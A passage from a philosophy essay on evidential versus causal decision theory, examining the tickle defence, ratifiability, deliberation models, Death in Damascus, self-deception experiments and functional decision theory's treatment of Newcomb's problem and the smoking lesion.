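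In 2014 Arif Ahmed, otherwise one of EDT's most committed defenders, gave a more concrete argument about the smoking lesion, which *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) quotes at length. If the lesion makes people smoke, it does so whether or not they have heard of it. But EDT and CDT give the same advice to someone who doesn't know that smoking is a sign of anything, so a lesion that worked by converting people to CDT would not affect these smokers. Since the lesion does affect them, it must work some other way, and desire is the obvious candidate.

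The argument fits the gum story well. In that story, natural selection gave carriers a taste for gum long before anyone published the two medical studies, so the gene can hardly work by changing how people respond to them.

### Metatickles and ratifiability

An agent may not feel anything as distinct as a craving. Eells claimed that a sophisticated agent can still always rely on a "metatickle", his term for knowledge of its own current beliefs and desires, including how far they already incline it toward one act or the other.

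Richard Jeffrey, who wrote EDT's standard formula, had a similar idea that did not mention common causes. He held that an agent acts on the beliefs it has at the end of deliberation, not those it started with. By then it practically knows what it is going to do, so seeing itself do it does not surprise it much.

Jeffrey turned this into a test called ratifiability. Imagine that the agent has decided on an act but has not yet performed it. The act is ratifiable if, given that decision, performing it is at least as good as doing anything else. Writing D(A) for the decision to do A, the condition is

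V(A | D(A)) ≥ V(B | D(A)) for every alternative B

The test treats deciding and doing as separate, so an agent must be able to suppose that it decides to abstain but then chews gum at the last moment.

Suppose the gene is correlated with the decision, and a last-minute slip would give no further information about the gene. The risks are then those in the table above, with the decision in place of the craving. Chewing is safer whichever act the agent has decided on, so chewing is ratifiable and abstaining is not.

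The same test favors taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. After deciding to take one box, the agent can expect $990,000 from doing so and $991,000 from taking both. After deciding to take both, it can expect $11,000 from doing so and $10,000 from taking one. So only the decision to take both boxes is ratifiable. This result assumes that the predictor foresees the agent's decision but not a slip in carrying it out. If the predictor also foresaw the slip, taking both boxes would be evidence that the opaque box was empty, whatever the agent had decided.

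### Deliberation step by step

Eells and Jeffrey didn't explain in much detail how an agent gets from its opening beliefs to its final ones. Brian Skyrms built a model of the process, and Huttegger's paper is an attempt to repair it.

In Skyrms's model, an agent facing Newcomb's problem assigns a probability, x, to taking both boxes. It works out which act has the higher evidential value and adjusts x to make that act more likely. From the change in x, the agent learns something about what it is likely to do, and so about what is in the opaque box. It then recalculates the two values, adjusts x again, and repeats the process.

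If the agent keeps its original conditional probabilities throughout, one-boxing always has the higher value and the agent ends up taking one box. To give the metatickle a chance to work, Skyrms assumed that the gap between the probability of the million given one-boxing and its probability given two-boxing closes smoothly as x approaches 0 or 1. This means that the act becomes less informative as the agent becomes surer of what it will do.

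This doesn't produce the result Eells and Jeffrey expected. One-boxing has the higher value as long as the gap is more than 0.001, because the thousand dollars is a thousandth of the million. An undecided agent therefore becomes more inclined to take one box. As it grows more confident, the gap shrinks, and when the gap reaches 0.001 the acts have equal value and deliberation stops. If the gap is 0.98 at x = 0.5, for instance, and is proportional to x(1 − x), this happens when x is about 0.00026. The agent is then 99.97% sure that it will take one box but, as Skyrms put it, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". An agent ends up certain of taking both boxes only if it was almost certain of that from the start.

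Eells replied in 1984 with a model in which agents also feel some urgency to make up their minds, which pushes them out of this indecision. Huttegger objects that a tendency to rush or to procrastinate isn't part of EDT. A model that needs such a tendency is a new theory, so it can't show that EDT itself agrees with CDT.

Huttegger's own model separates two processes that Skyrms had linked. The agent still moves toward the act with the higher value, but its two conditional probabilities keep approaching each other whether or not x is close to 0 or 1. Huttegger argues that a tie between the acts gives the agent no reason to stop deliberating, since it may have more to learn about its own inclinations if the acts are still correlated with the contents of the box. The agent may at first move toward taking one box, but it reverses direction once the gap between the two probabilities falls below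 0.001, and it ends up certain that it will take both. This happens under a wide range of assumptions about the speed of each process.

The gum case works the same way. Suppose the agent starts with a 95% probability of having the gene given chewing and 5% given abstaining, and the two figures approach 50% at the same rate. Abstaining looks better until they reach about 54% and 46%, after which chewing does.

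Huttegger assumes that deliberation brings the conditional probabilities together, so his model can't prove that it does. The model does show that Skyrms's obstacle isn't fatal if the metatickle idea is otherwise sound. Huttegger acknowledges that the probabilities will not always converge, because deliberation can cycle and an agent may be unable to discover some evidence about its choices through introspection.

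### Death in Damascus

Khan accepts Huttegger's result for Newcomb's problem and asks whether it extends to cases where CDT itself does not easily yield a decision. In Death in Damascus, a case from Gibbard and Harper, Tereza meets Death, who tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already written a place in his appointment book, and he predicts people's movements reliably. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Survival adds 10 to her utility, and fleeing subtracts 1.

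| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

If Death is right 99% of the time, staying has an evidential value of 0.1 and fleeing has one of −0.9. EDT therefore tells Tereza to stay and save herself the fare. CDT gives her no such stable advice. When she expects to stay, Death is probably coming to Damascus and she would do better to flee. When she expects to flee, he is probably going to Aleppo and she would do better to stay. Neither act is ratifiable. Some causal theorists, including James Joyce, recommend using a chance device that makes her flee with a probability at which the two acts are equally good. (Khan gives this probability as 0.474, but the payoffs above and a 99% reliable Death give 0.449. The argument works with either figure.)

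Huttegger's model doesn't lead an evidential agent to this mixture. Staying and fleeing are tied when the probability that Death is in Aleppo if she stays and the probability that he is there if she flees add up to 0.9. Tereza starts with 0.01 and 0.99, which add up to 1. If the two figures approach each other at the same rate, their sum never changes, so staying remains better and she ends up certain to stay. If the sum had started below 0.9, she would have ended up certain to flee. She would reach the mixture only if she started at a sum of exactly 0.9 with the right probability of fleeing, or if the two figures changed at different rates and met at precisely the right moment. Khan finds both possibilities contrived.

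Newcomb's problem avoids this because the comparison depends on the difference between the two conditional probabilities, which self-knowledge is supposed to shrink. Taking both boxes is better once that difference is zero, however the agent got it there. The gum case also passes Khan's test. If the probability of the gene is the same for both acts, chewing is safer whatever that probability is, so it doesn't matter how the agent made the two probabilities equal.

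Khan's result therefore counts against the ambitious claim that enough self-knowledge turns EDT into CDT, but not against the tickle defence as a reply to Solomon's problem. Evidentialists may not want EDT to agree with CDT about Damascus, since the case more often serves as an objection to CDT.

### Agents who misread their own motives

David Lewis objected to the second premise. He granted that a fully rational agent could not face a problem like the gum case, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he argued that a decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. They may be unable to tell how strong a desire is before acting on it, or may act on something other than beliefs and desires.

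Huttegger replies that every decision theory makes demands that ordinary people can't meet. CDT requires an agent to identify and weigh all the relevant causal relationships, which may be as hard as introspection. An agent who can't supply EDT with its inputs is not a fair test if the aim is to compare the best versions of the two theories. He adds, following Robert Stalnaker, that people can know their own beliefs without being able to put them into words, because if beliefs can be unconscious, beliefs about them can be too.

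This is a reasonable defence of EDT as an ideal. It is less helpful to someone who is wondering whether to chew gum, and there is some evidence that people can be wrong about their motives in the way that matters here. *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (Quattrone and Tversky, 1984) reports an experiment in which 38 undergraduates held a forearm in circulating cold water, exercised, and then put the arm back in the water. According to the Stanford University News Service, the researchers had told them that the study was about how rapid changes in temperature affect heart rate after exercise. Between the two trials, the researchers also told the students that there were two types of heart, one healthier than the other. They told some students that people with the healthier type could tolerate more cold after exercise, and told others that such people could tolerate less.

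Tolerance shifted toward whichever result was the healthier sign, even though holding on longer can't give anyone a better heart. On average, students in the first group kept their arms in the water about 12 seconds longer than before, and those in the second took them out about 8 seconds sooner. Most denied consciously trying to change.

The denials are a problem for the tickle defence. A student who knew she was holding on to get a good diagnosis would have had to discount the extra seconds, because they would reflect her effort and not her heart. The result could reassure her only if she overlooked that effort. Some students may instead have wanted to seem healthy to the experimenters, which would also explain a shift in both directions. But if these students sincerely denied trying, they were still mistaken about their motives.

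Later work found the same pattern. Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman, in *Effort denial in self-deception*, describe an experiment in which women changed their pain tolerance to produce good news about the future quality of their skin, while their own ratings of their effort implied the opposite. The proposed explanation is that people are unsure how far an action was a free choice or outside their control, and shift between the two accounts as it suits them. Sloman (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, found a limit to this effect in four experiments with a dot-tracking task in which speed was supposedly a sign of intelligence. Participants deceived themselves when the feedback on their performance was vague, but not when it gave precise figures.

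None of these experiments involved a craving, which is probably easier to notice than a small change in effort, but they still make it doubtful that the second premise holds for people in general. In the gum example, the agent without a craving could tolerate a rise of only about four percentage points, so a modest failure of self-knowledge would be enough for EDT to forbid the gum.

### A gene that changes the decision rule

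Neal attacks the first premise with a story designed to get around Ahmed's argument. In the story, everybody once believed, wrongly, that smokers got cancer more often than other people, though not because of the smoking. Everybody also wanted to smoke, but wanted much more to avoid cancer. With these beliefs and desires, some people smoked and others refrained. Researchers later discovered that there really was such a correlation. They also randomly assigned people to smoke or abstain and found no difference in cancer rates. Interviews revealed no difference between smokers' and non-smokers' beliefs or desires.

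A lesion could hardly produce this correlation through desire, since everyone has the same desires. The remaining explanation is that the lesion causes cancer and also leads people to use a decision rule that recommends smoking, such as CDT. Ahmed had pointed to smokers who don't know about the correlation, but Neal's story has no such people.

Neal replies to Eells that a gene could fail to affect the decision rule of rational people only if they had all worked out the correct decision theory. Trying to be rational is not enough. People have debated Newcomb's problem for 57 years, and whichever side is right, many careful people have been wrong for decades.

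In this story there is no revealing tickle before the choice. Someone who decides to smoke learns from the decision that cancer is likely, so EDT seems to recommend abstaining. Neal thinks one should smoke anyway. He compares the case to noticing that people who act in ways one considers rational get cancer more often than people who don't. Few would try to protect themselves by doing things they considered irrational. He concedes that his story is implausible, though not much more so than the usual one, and that he is relying on intuition. An evidentialist could accept that one should abstain here, but would then have to explain why smoking seems so clearly right when the lesion works through desire.

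Another possible reply extends the agent's self-knowledge to its decision rule. If an agent is sure that it follows EDT, and the lesion mostly leads people to follow CDT, the agent can already be fairly confident that it doesn't have the lesion. Smoking wouldn't change that, so under EDT it should smoke. But any other EDT follower with the same self-knowledge would smoke too, and the correlation in Neal's story depended on some rule leading people to abstain. The reply works for agents who know which rule they follow, but the people in the story may not find out which argument persuades them until they have chosen.

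Neal also suspects that the tickle defence is "perhaps too clever". Nearly everyone agrees immediately that one should smoke in the original case, and it is hard to believe that they reason about what their cravings screen off. More likely, they see that smoking does no harm. This suggests that EDT gives the right advice for a reason that has little to do with why that advice is right, but it doesn't refute the defence, which only has to show that EDT gives the right advice.

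### Robots that cannot see what they want

Another thought experiment rules out the tickle by design. A factory makes equal numbers of two kinds of robot. One kind loves smoking and values it at +10. The other doesn't care for it and values it at −1 because of the expense. Every robot values being destroyed at −100. A hunter uses a list of serial numbers, which no robot can see, to destroy all the smoke-lovers, whether or not they smoke. The robots use their desires to calculate the value of each act, but the part of them that holds beliefs has no access to those desires or to the calculation.

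Under CDT, a smoke-lover should smoke, because smoking is a harmless pleasure for it. Under EDT, it has a reason not to, because smoking is evidence that it is the kind of robot the hunter destroys. Smoke-lovers that follow EDT settle at the rate where smoking raises the probability of being a smoke-lover by ten percentage points, which exactly cancels the pleasure. If every robot smokes 1% of the time by accident, that rate is about 1.5%. The smoke-lovers can't all smoke while the other robots abstain, because smoking would then be conclusive evidence that the hunter will destroy them. Nor can both kinds smoke equally often, because smoking would then be no evidence at all and the smoke-lovers would start.

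One answer is that these robots are inconsistent. A smoke-lover counts the full +10 for smoking while being uncertain whether it likes smoking. If it instead averaged over the desires it might have, smoking would be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4.5 more than not smoking. Robots of both kinds would get this result and smoke, so smoking would no longer be evidence of anything.

The same ignorance of its own kind can also mislead a robot that follows CDT. Suppose that the robots don't mind being destroyed, but that smoking later makes a smoke-lover very ill. Smoking is then worth −90 to a smoke-lover that survives and +10 to one that the hunter destroys before it falls ill. Not smoking is worth 0, and the other kind of robot never has a reason to smoke. A smoke-lover that follows CDT puts its chance of being destroyed at 50%, values smoking at −40, and abstains. A smoke-lover that follows EDT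 reasons that only a smoke-lover would choose to smoke, so if it smokes, the hunter is certain to destroy it. That makes smoking worth +10, so it smokes. EDT gives the better result, since the hunter is in fact coming for the robot.

A causal theorist can say that caution was sensible for a robot that didn't know which kind it was. That is fair, but it makes the case a weak objection to EDT in particular. The robots go wrong because their designer kept their desires from informing their beliefs. People are often unsure what they want, but rarely to this degree.

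### Whether the defence requires taking both boxes

If self-knowledge screens off a gene, then perhaps it should screen off a prediction too. Eells and Jeffrey welcomed this conclusion because they wanted EDT to agree with CDT about Newcomb's problem. But it is a serious drawback for an evidentialist who wants to take one box in Newcomb's problem and still chew gum in the gene case.

Imperfect self-knowledge can sometimes lead the agent both to chew the gum and to take one box. Suppose introspection leaves a gap of two percentage points in each problem. In the gum example, this is too small to outweigh the gum's protection, so the agent chews. In Newcomb's problem, two percentage points of a million dollars is $20,000, so the agent gives up the $1,000 and takes one box. This result depends on the stakes, not on any difference between genes and predictors. In the version of the smoking case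 with the same payoffs as Newcomb's problem, the same gap would also make the agent give up smoking.

A better reason to treat the problems differently is that the first premise looks false in Newcomb's problem. As Neal observes, all the participants, by stipulation, know the set-up and prefer more money to less, so a predictor can't use differences in belief or desire to tell them apart. It has to pick up on how they reason. Ahmed similarly accepts that a common cause may affect how people deliberate in the prisoner's dilemma. This is compatible with his dismissal of the same idea for the lesion, though Neal finds the combination odd. It is ordinary for two similar people to reason alike, but it would be much stranger for a cancer-causing lesion to determine which theory of rational choice someone accepts.

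The metatickle is harder to dismiss, because it includes the agent's provisional decision. An agent that notices it is leaning toward taking one box has evidence that the box is full, and might then be tempted to switch and take both. But the predictor was trying to foresee the final choice. An agent that always switches at the last moment is a two-boxer, and a good predictor would have expected the switch. Neal defines the problem so that nothing a participant knows while deliberating, including "an initial inclination to take one box", should change its confidence that the predictor has foreseen its eventual choice. On that definition, the metatickle can't remove the correlation while the agent is still deliberating.

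Huttegger allows that if an agent believes the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does, its two conditional probabilities may stay far apart, and it may take one box. But he regards this as an uncomfortable position, because such an agent doesn't expect to act "with integrity", by which he means purely on its beliefs, desires and a decision rule it endorses. It thinks hidden factors help to determine its choice, so it looks at itself partly as an observer would. He adds that a causal theorist in the same position would have the same problem, and might take both boxes without believing that its own reasons fully explained the choice.

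Huttegger compares his view to the philosopher Frank Ramsey's stronger view that a person's present choice never gives that person evidence about the past. If Ramsey was right, EDT always recommends taking both boxes. Huttegger claims this only for agents who act with integrity. Even that may underestimate the case for one-boxing, because a predictor doesn't need to know of any hidden influence on the agent. It could have gone through the agent's reasoning before the agent did.

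## The reply that population statistics are not the agent's own probabilities

Proponents of the tickle defence accept the figures from the medical studies but argue that what the agent knows about its own cravings makes them irrelevant. Another reply is that the figures were never the agent's own probabilities. In the gum example, 95% of chewers and 5% of abstainers carry the gene, but most of those people presumably chewed or abstained out of taste or habit, before anyone had heard of the gene. The EDT formula instead requires the probability this agent should assign to having the gene if it abstains, given everything it knows, including its reason for abstaining.

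People often make this distinction. Almost everyone who owns an Olympic sprinting medal is very fast, but a slow runner who borrows one in the hope of running faster has no reason to expect that he will. The correlation holds among people who won their medals, and the borrower knows he didn't win his.

### Abstaining because of the studies

An accurate population statistic can mislead people who act on it. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 abstainers like gum as much as chewers do and gave it up only after reading the studies, and that 95 of them carry the gene, the same rate as among chewers. If 405 of the other 9,900 abstainers also carry it, abstainers' overall rate is still 5%. A gum-lover who gave up gum because of that 5% would join the 100, not the 9,900. Like the agent with the craving, this person is safer chewing gum, so EDT recommends it.

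Dohrn's *Egan and Agents* reconstructs a version of this argument that the philosopher Huw Price published in 1986 and 1991. Price's character Coco loves chocolate and suffers from migraines. A bodily state that precedes the migraines also makes people eat chocolate, but the chocolate itself does no harm. If Coco abstains only to avoid the bad news that eating chocolate would bring, his abstaining has an explanation that doesn't involve his bodily state. He belongs to a subclass of abstainers, and the principle of total evidence (the rule that a probability judgement should use all the relevant evidence available) requires him to use the migraine rate for that subclass.

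This reply overlaps with the tickle defence, but it depends on the agent's reason for acting rather than on a feeling it has beforehand. As a result, it doesn't carry over to Newcomb's problem. Someone who takes one box to have evidence of a million dollars also belongs to a subclass, but a good predictor foresees the choices of people in that subclass as accurately as anyone else's. An evidentialist can therefore chew the gum and still take one box, a combination that was awkward for the tickle defence.

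Price's next step is weaker. He held that Coco cannot know the rate for his subclass and should therefore ignore the correlation. But ignorance alone doesn't give an agent a reason to chew the gum. An agent that has no idea whether the rate among abstainers like itself is 5%, 95% or something in between might settle on 50%. Its risk if it abstained would then be 55%, well below the chewer's 85%, and EDT would forbid chewing the gum. A defender of the reply needs a positive reason to think that the rate is close to 95%.

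Dohrn finds another problem, using a case that Andy Egan published in 2007. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. If he refrains in order to avoid evidence that he is a psychopath, he too belongs to a subclass with an unknown rate. By Price's reasoning he should ignore the correlation and press, which seems a terrible idea. Dohrn's correction is that only the rate among people who refrain for this reason is unknown. If Paul presses, he is probably a psychopath and will die, but if he refrains, the button won't kill him, whatever his motive.

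### If everyone followed EDT

The statistics in these stories are also hard to reconcile with a population of people who follow EDT. If everyone in the smoking case does what EDT supposedly recommends, nobody smokes. Without smokers, there can't be a higher rate of the lesion among smokers, so the agent has no data from people like itself to support the belief that made it abstain.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede this, although they otherwise use the problem to argue against EDT. They say that the probability distribution they gave to Eve, their evidential agent, "lies to her". It would be accurate only if the people around Eve used a different decision procedure from hers and she was unaware of both this and her own desires. They call the problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to drop it.

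The concession doesn't show that EDT permits smoking. Evidential reasoners could all abstain or all smoke, depending on what they believe about the act that none of them performs. If they all abstain, nobody can test the belief that a person who chose to smoke would probably have the lesion, and if they all smoke, nobody can test the belief that an abstainer would probably be free of it. The argument does show that the agent can't get those beliefs from the behavior of agents like itself.

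### Acts the agent is certain not to perform

An agent that is certain it will abstain gives smoking a probability of zero. The probability of the lesion given smoking is then zero divided by zero, so the EDT formula leaves the value of smoking undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Wolfgang Spohn with pointing out in 1977 that an evidential agent can do anything if its prior beliefs are extreme enough. If Eve has to choose between $1 and $100 and is certain that she will take the $1, she can't evaluate taking the $100, so she takes the $1. In Newcomb's problem, she takes one box or both, whichever she was already certain she would take. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that metatickles and ratifiability lead an evidential agent to take both boxes in this way, by reducing the probability of taking one box to zero.

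The usual defence is that nobody should be completely certain about their own future acts. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with another case, in which Eve chooses between $1 and $100, and a cosmic ray has a tiny chance of making her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If a ray strikes, she needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. Suppose she is almost certain that she is the sort of agent who takes the $1. Taking the $100 would then be a sign that a ray had struck her, and she would lose $900 overall. So she takes the $1, and she is right that taking the $100 would indicate a strike, because she takes it only when a ray strikes.

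Eve makes this mistake only if she is extremely confident that she won't decide on the $100. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, she takes the $1 only if she thinks her chance of deciding on the $100 is below about nine in a million. However, the EDT formula doesn't rule out that much confidence.

A gene could cause the same trouble, with less extreme numbers. Suppose that half of all agents carry the gum gene and that it has no influence on what they decide. But 2% of carriers who decide to abstain absent-mindedly chew anyway, compared with 0.1% of non-carriers. The death rates from the gum table then give these risks:

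| | Risk if it chews | Risk if it abstains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent almost certain that it will decide to abstain | 85.1% | 54.6% |
| Agent that thinks either decision equally likely | 48.9% | 54.6% |

Under EDT, the first agent should abstain and the second should chew, although they differ only in what they expect of themselves. The first agent treats chewing as a slip, and most people who slip are carriers. An evidentialist could say that the agent should evaluate decisions instead of bodily movements, since a decision to chew is no evidence of the gene here. But if the agent were certain it would never decide to chew, calculating the expected utility of that decision would again require dividing by zero.

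One way to keep the formula usable is to treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of calculating them as ratios, so that an agent can assign a probability to the lesion given smoking even if it is sure it won't smoke. Another is to deny, as some philosophers do, that a deliberating agent has probabilities for its own acts. Neither proposal determines what the probability of the lesion given smoking should be, so the agent still needs some basis for it.

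### Price's view of causation

Price later defended a view that would supply one. On this view, to believe that A causes B is, roughly, to treat A as evidence for B when deciding whether to do A. Price (2011) develops this view in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* by comparing causation with chance. David Lewis held that someone who knows the chance of an event should normally be confident in it to the same degree, and that nobody could understand chance without understanding this link to belief. Price thinks causation has a similar link to the conditional probabilities that EDT uses.

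Lewis allowed exceptions to the rule linking chance to belief. If a reliable crystal ball shows that a fair coin will land tails, it would be foolish to remain 50% confident in heads. Ned Hall agreed but described the case differently. He held that the ball makes the chances strange, so the rule needs no exceptions. Price says the same about Newcomb's problem. If taking one box is such good evidence of a million dollars, then causation is strange there, and the choice counts as a cause of what is in the box.

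Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, turn this into a dilemma for causal theorists. Their example comes from a 1954 paper by Michael Dummett. A man finds that an envelope never contains a bill if he says "Click!" before opening it. He keeps this up for months and can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational for him to go on saying the word, even though each envelope was already sealed when he spoke. Price and Liu give the case the same structure as Newcomb's problem by adding a charge of tuppence for each "Click!", so that the man is tuppence better off if he keeps quiet, whatever is in the envelope.

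A causal theorist will want to say that the word doesn't cause the absence of a bill. If the reason is that causes never come after their effects, the theorist has to explain why a rule about rational action should include that restriction when the people who say "Click!" are the ones who get no bills. If the reason is that paying for the word would be irrational, the theorist has used a judgement about rationality to settle the causal facts, and can't also use those facts to support it.

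Price and Liu propose a lazy strategy for evidentialists. Faced with a supposed Newcomb problem, an evidentialist should ask the causal theorist whether people who choose the act with the better news will do better in the long run. If the causal theorist can show that they won't, without relying on disputed claims about causes, the evidentialist adopts the explanation and changes her advice. In the smoking case, people who would otherwise have smoked but gave it up to lower their probability of cancer have the gene as often as smokers do, so they get cancer just as often and enjoy themselves less. In Newcomb's problem, both sides agree that one-boxers end up richer, so the evidentialist takes one box.

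This separates the two problems the way many people want. The weak point is the claim that people who quit for this reason have the gene as often as smokers. That seems right if the gene works by giving people a taste for smoking, but it would be false in Neal's story, where a lesion changes the rule by which people decide. There, people who abstain on evidential grounds get cancer less often, and the method seems to imply that evidentialists should abstain too. The dilemma also does less damage to a causal theorist who doesn't rely on the direction of time and simply finds it obvious that an act can't improve what it doesn't influence. Price and Liu would say that this begs the question, and it does, though perhaps no more than Dummett's confidence in saying "Click!" does.

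### Dohrn's equal probabilities

Dohrn's own proposal keeps the EDT formula and changes the probabilities that go into it. Coco is either in the pre-migraine state or not, and he knows that his choice won't affect this. If he is, EDT overvalues abstaining, because it treats him as probably free of the state, and if he isn't, it undervalues eating chocolate. So Coco knows in advance that the comparison between the two acts will be misleading, although he doesn't know which act's value will be wrong.

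Dohrn proposes that, for this decision only, Coco should replace the two conditional probabilities with equal "fictive" ones, by default the average of the original two. Suppose that a migraine is worth −100 to him and chocolate is worth 1, and that his probability of being in the state is 0.9 if he eats and 0.2 if he abstains. Ordinary EDT gives eating a value of 0.9 × (−100) + 1 = −89 and abstaining a value of −20. If he uses the average of 0.55 for both probabilities, eating is worth −54 and abstaining −55, so he eats. In the gum case, the same procedure replaces 95% and 5% with 50%, which gives the causal theorist's figures of 48.5% and 55%.

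The choice of average makes no difference to Coco, since any number would do as long as it was the same for both acts. It does matter to Paul. Dohrn wants him to take seriously what pressing the button would reveal, and so uses the average of the conditional probabilities instead of Paul's low initial probability of being a psychopath. If Paul dislikes being a psychopath (−10), would like to be rid of the others (20) and very much dislikes being killed (−100), then with the same 0.55, pressing is worth −51.5 and not pressing is worth −5.5. (In Dohrn's example Paul starts at 25%, and CDT would tell him not to press either. With these payoffs, it recommends pressing only when his initial probability is below one in six.)

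Unlike Price's method, the proposal leads an agent to take both boxes. The contents of the opaque box are as independent of the choice as the state of Coco's body, so the agent should use the same probability for both acts, which makes taking both boxes better by $1,000. Dohrn's account of the error also assumes that a difference in probability between the acts is misleading whenever the agent has no causal influence over the matter. Dohrn admits that this goes beyond EDT's usual premises but argues that an evidentialist can accept it on purely epistemic grounds. An evidentialist who takes one box would disagree, because she thinks the difference correctly reflects which agents find the million.

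### Whether causation does the work

An agent may be confident that people who abstain because of the studies are as likely as chewers to carry the gene. It presumably thinks so because it knows that the gene gives people a taste for gum and that reading a study changes neither the taste nor the gene. These are causal beliefs. If the agent uses them to determine which correlations apply to it, EDT may be giving the right advice only because the agent has already done the reasoning that causal decision theory calls for.

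Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, makes this objection in a sharp form. If an evidentialist may use any causal reasoning to set the conditional probabilities, the evidentialist could simply stipulate a distribution Q on which

Q(cancer | smoking) = P(cancer | do(smoking))

and do the same for not smoking. EDT would then always agree with CDT, without any need for tickles. Vassend thinks that this would leave hardly any difference between the theories.

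Evidentialists answer that causal beliefs are evidence like any other. A doctor who knows that hospitals gave a drug mainly to their sickest patients can use that knowledge under EDT, so she won't treat the high death rate among those patients as a reason to withhold the drug. But an agent can't believe whatever is convenient. To copy CDT in Newcomb's problem, the agent would have to think that the opaque box is equally likely to be full whichever choice it makes, and it can't honestly believe that if it knows the predictor is right 99% of the time.

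This seems a good answer to the charge that EDT would become CDT under another name, since the two still disagree about Newcomb's problem. But EDT loses some of the simplicity that made it attractive. Although its formula still doesn't mention causes, the agent needs to know a good deal about them before it can assign the probabilities.

### The computer that mostly works

Vassend also argues that EDT can't represent a common kind of inference, whatever the agent conditions on. Suppose someone's computer freezes about once every three weeks. There is no repair shop nearby and the owner knows nothing about computers, so it seems best to leave the machine alone. The reasoning is that leaving it alone won't change how likely it is to work, while any tinkering will make it less likely to work.

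In EDT's terms, the probability that the computer works given that the owner leaves it alone should equal the unconditional probability that it works, and the probability given tinkering should be lower. But the unconditional probability is an average of the conditional ones. Suppose the computer has a two-thirds chance of getting through the week if left alone and one-third if the owner tinkers, and she thinks she is 10% likely to tinker. The unconditional probability is then 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3, or about 63%. Leaving the computer alone raises the probability from 63% to 67%, although it was supposed to make no difference.

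CDT avoids this by using two probability distributions, one for the undisturbed machine and one for what would happen if the owner interfered. Vassend illustrates the difference with a mechanism that works when two parts, U and X, are in matching positions. U is about equally likely to be in either position, and X usually follows it. If X follows U 90% of the time, the undisturbed mechanism works 90% of the time. Forcing X into either position breaks its connection with U, and the mechanism then works only half the time. If the owner does nothing, the original distribution still applies.

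Vassend's proof of a contradiction has a gap. It multiplies each inequality by the probability of the corresponding act, but this step fails if that probability is zero, because both sides then become zero. If the owner is certain that she will leave the computer alone, both of her claims can be true, at least if conditional probabilities are basic, as they are in Vassend's treatment. This helps evidentialists little, because the owner can then reason in the natural way only if she already knows what she will do.

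A better reply is to accept that leaving the computer alone raises the probability that it works. Vassend objects that the owner could then no longer set her unconditional probability to match how often the computer has worked in the past. But the owner presumably left it alone during those weeks, so she can use the record to estimate how likely it is to work *if she leaves it alone*, which is the probability EDT needs. She can then choose by comparing this with the much lower probability that it works if she tinkers, without needing an unconditional probability. Vassend is right that EDT can't represent the thought that doing nothing makes no difference, but it can still recommend the right option for an understandable reason.

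### When the correlation survives

In the remaining case, nothing the agent knows removes the correlation. After taking into account its cravings, its reasons, the rule it follows and everything it knows about how the gene works, it still assigns a 95% probability to having the gene if it chews and 5% if it abstains. An evidentialist can then accept that the agent should abstain, because as far as the agent can tell, 85% of people in its position who chew will die of abscesses, compared with 15% of those who abstain.

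Dummett's envelope example offers some support for this. If a correlation has held for months and survived every attempt to explain it away, refusing to use it can seem stubborn. But Dummett required that the man have no alternative causal explanation for the missing bills. In Solomon's problem the gene is such an explanation, so an evidentialist who abstains from gum goes further than Dummett did. She must also admit that gum would have improved her chances whether or not she had the gene.

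Such a case would be strange, because agents with the same evidence, desires and decision rule would normally make the same choice. There would then be no correlation among them. For a correlation to remain, the gene would have to lead some of them to chew and others to abstain through a difference that none of them could detect. A taste for gum wouldn't do this, because they would notice it. The gene would have to influence how the same reasoning turns out in different people, as the lesion does in Neal's story. An evidentialist who would abstain even then can at least say that most people who find it obvious that the agent should chew are not imagining this kind of gene.

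## Functional decision theory's distinction between a gene and a predictor

Nozick challenged one-boxers to name a difference between Newcomb's problem and the Solomon-type cases that would justify following dominance in one but not the other. Yudkowsky complains that most two-boxers have since treated the apparent difference as a psychological illusion. Evidentialists do find a difference, mostly in how much an act reveals to the agent, which depends on what the agent already knows. Functional decision theorists instead find it in how the gene and the predictor work, since a good predictor, unlike a gene, works out what the agent's reasoning will lead to.

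### Binding oneself in advance

Yudkowsky first argues for a real difference by imagining a CDT agent that can make resolutions it cannot break, and that hears about Newcomb's problem before the predictor examines the agent. If the agent resolves to take one box, the predictor will probably notice and fill the opaque box. CDT recommends the resolution because it helps cause the money to be there. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent bound to one box can expect $990,000, while an agent that will take both can expect $11,000. A causal agent should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 to bind itself.

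The same agent would refuse to bind itself to abstain from gum. Binding itself can't remove the gene, and without gum its risk of death would rise from 48.5% to 55%. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same comparison with smoking, crediting Burgess (2004). Even if the agent could bind itself before the cancer spread, it would give up the pleasure of smoking without improving its chance of survival.

This shows that the two problems differ in what happens before the choice, but it doesn't show that anyone should take one box after the predictor has left. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Burgess and the causal theorist James Joyce both think it rational to want the commitment beforehand and to take both boxes without it. Yudkowsky and Soares find it odd that the correct theory of rational choice would advise people to abandon it as soon as they could. They want a rule under which an agent acts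 as it would have committed itself to act. This requires a connection between the choice and the prediction that still exists when the agent faces the boxes.

### Two calculators and one sum

Yudkowsky illustrates the connection with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both about to multiply 678 by 987. They will display their results at the same moment and are too far apart for any signal to pass between them. An observer has inspected both machines transistor by transistor and knows they work, but hasn't done the multiplication. A reliable source tells the observer that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168.

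The observer should think each number is 50% likely to appear in Mongolia and 50% likely to appear on Neptune. Because the machines will show the same number, the probability that both show 669,186 is also 50%. If the two displays were independent, it would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

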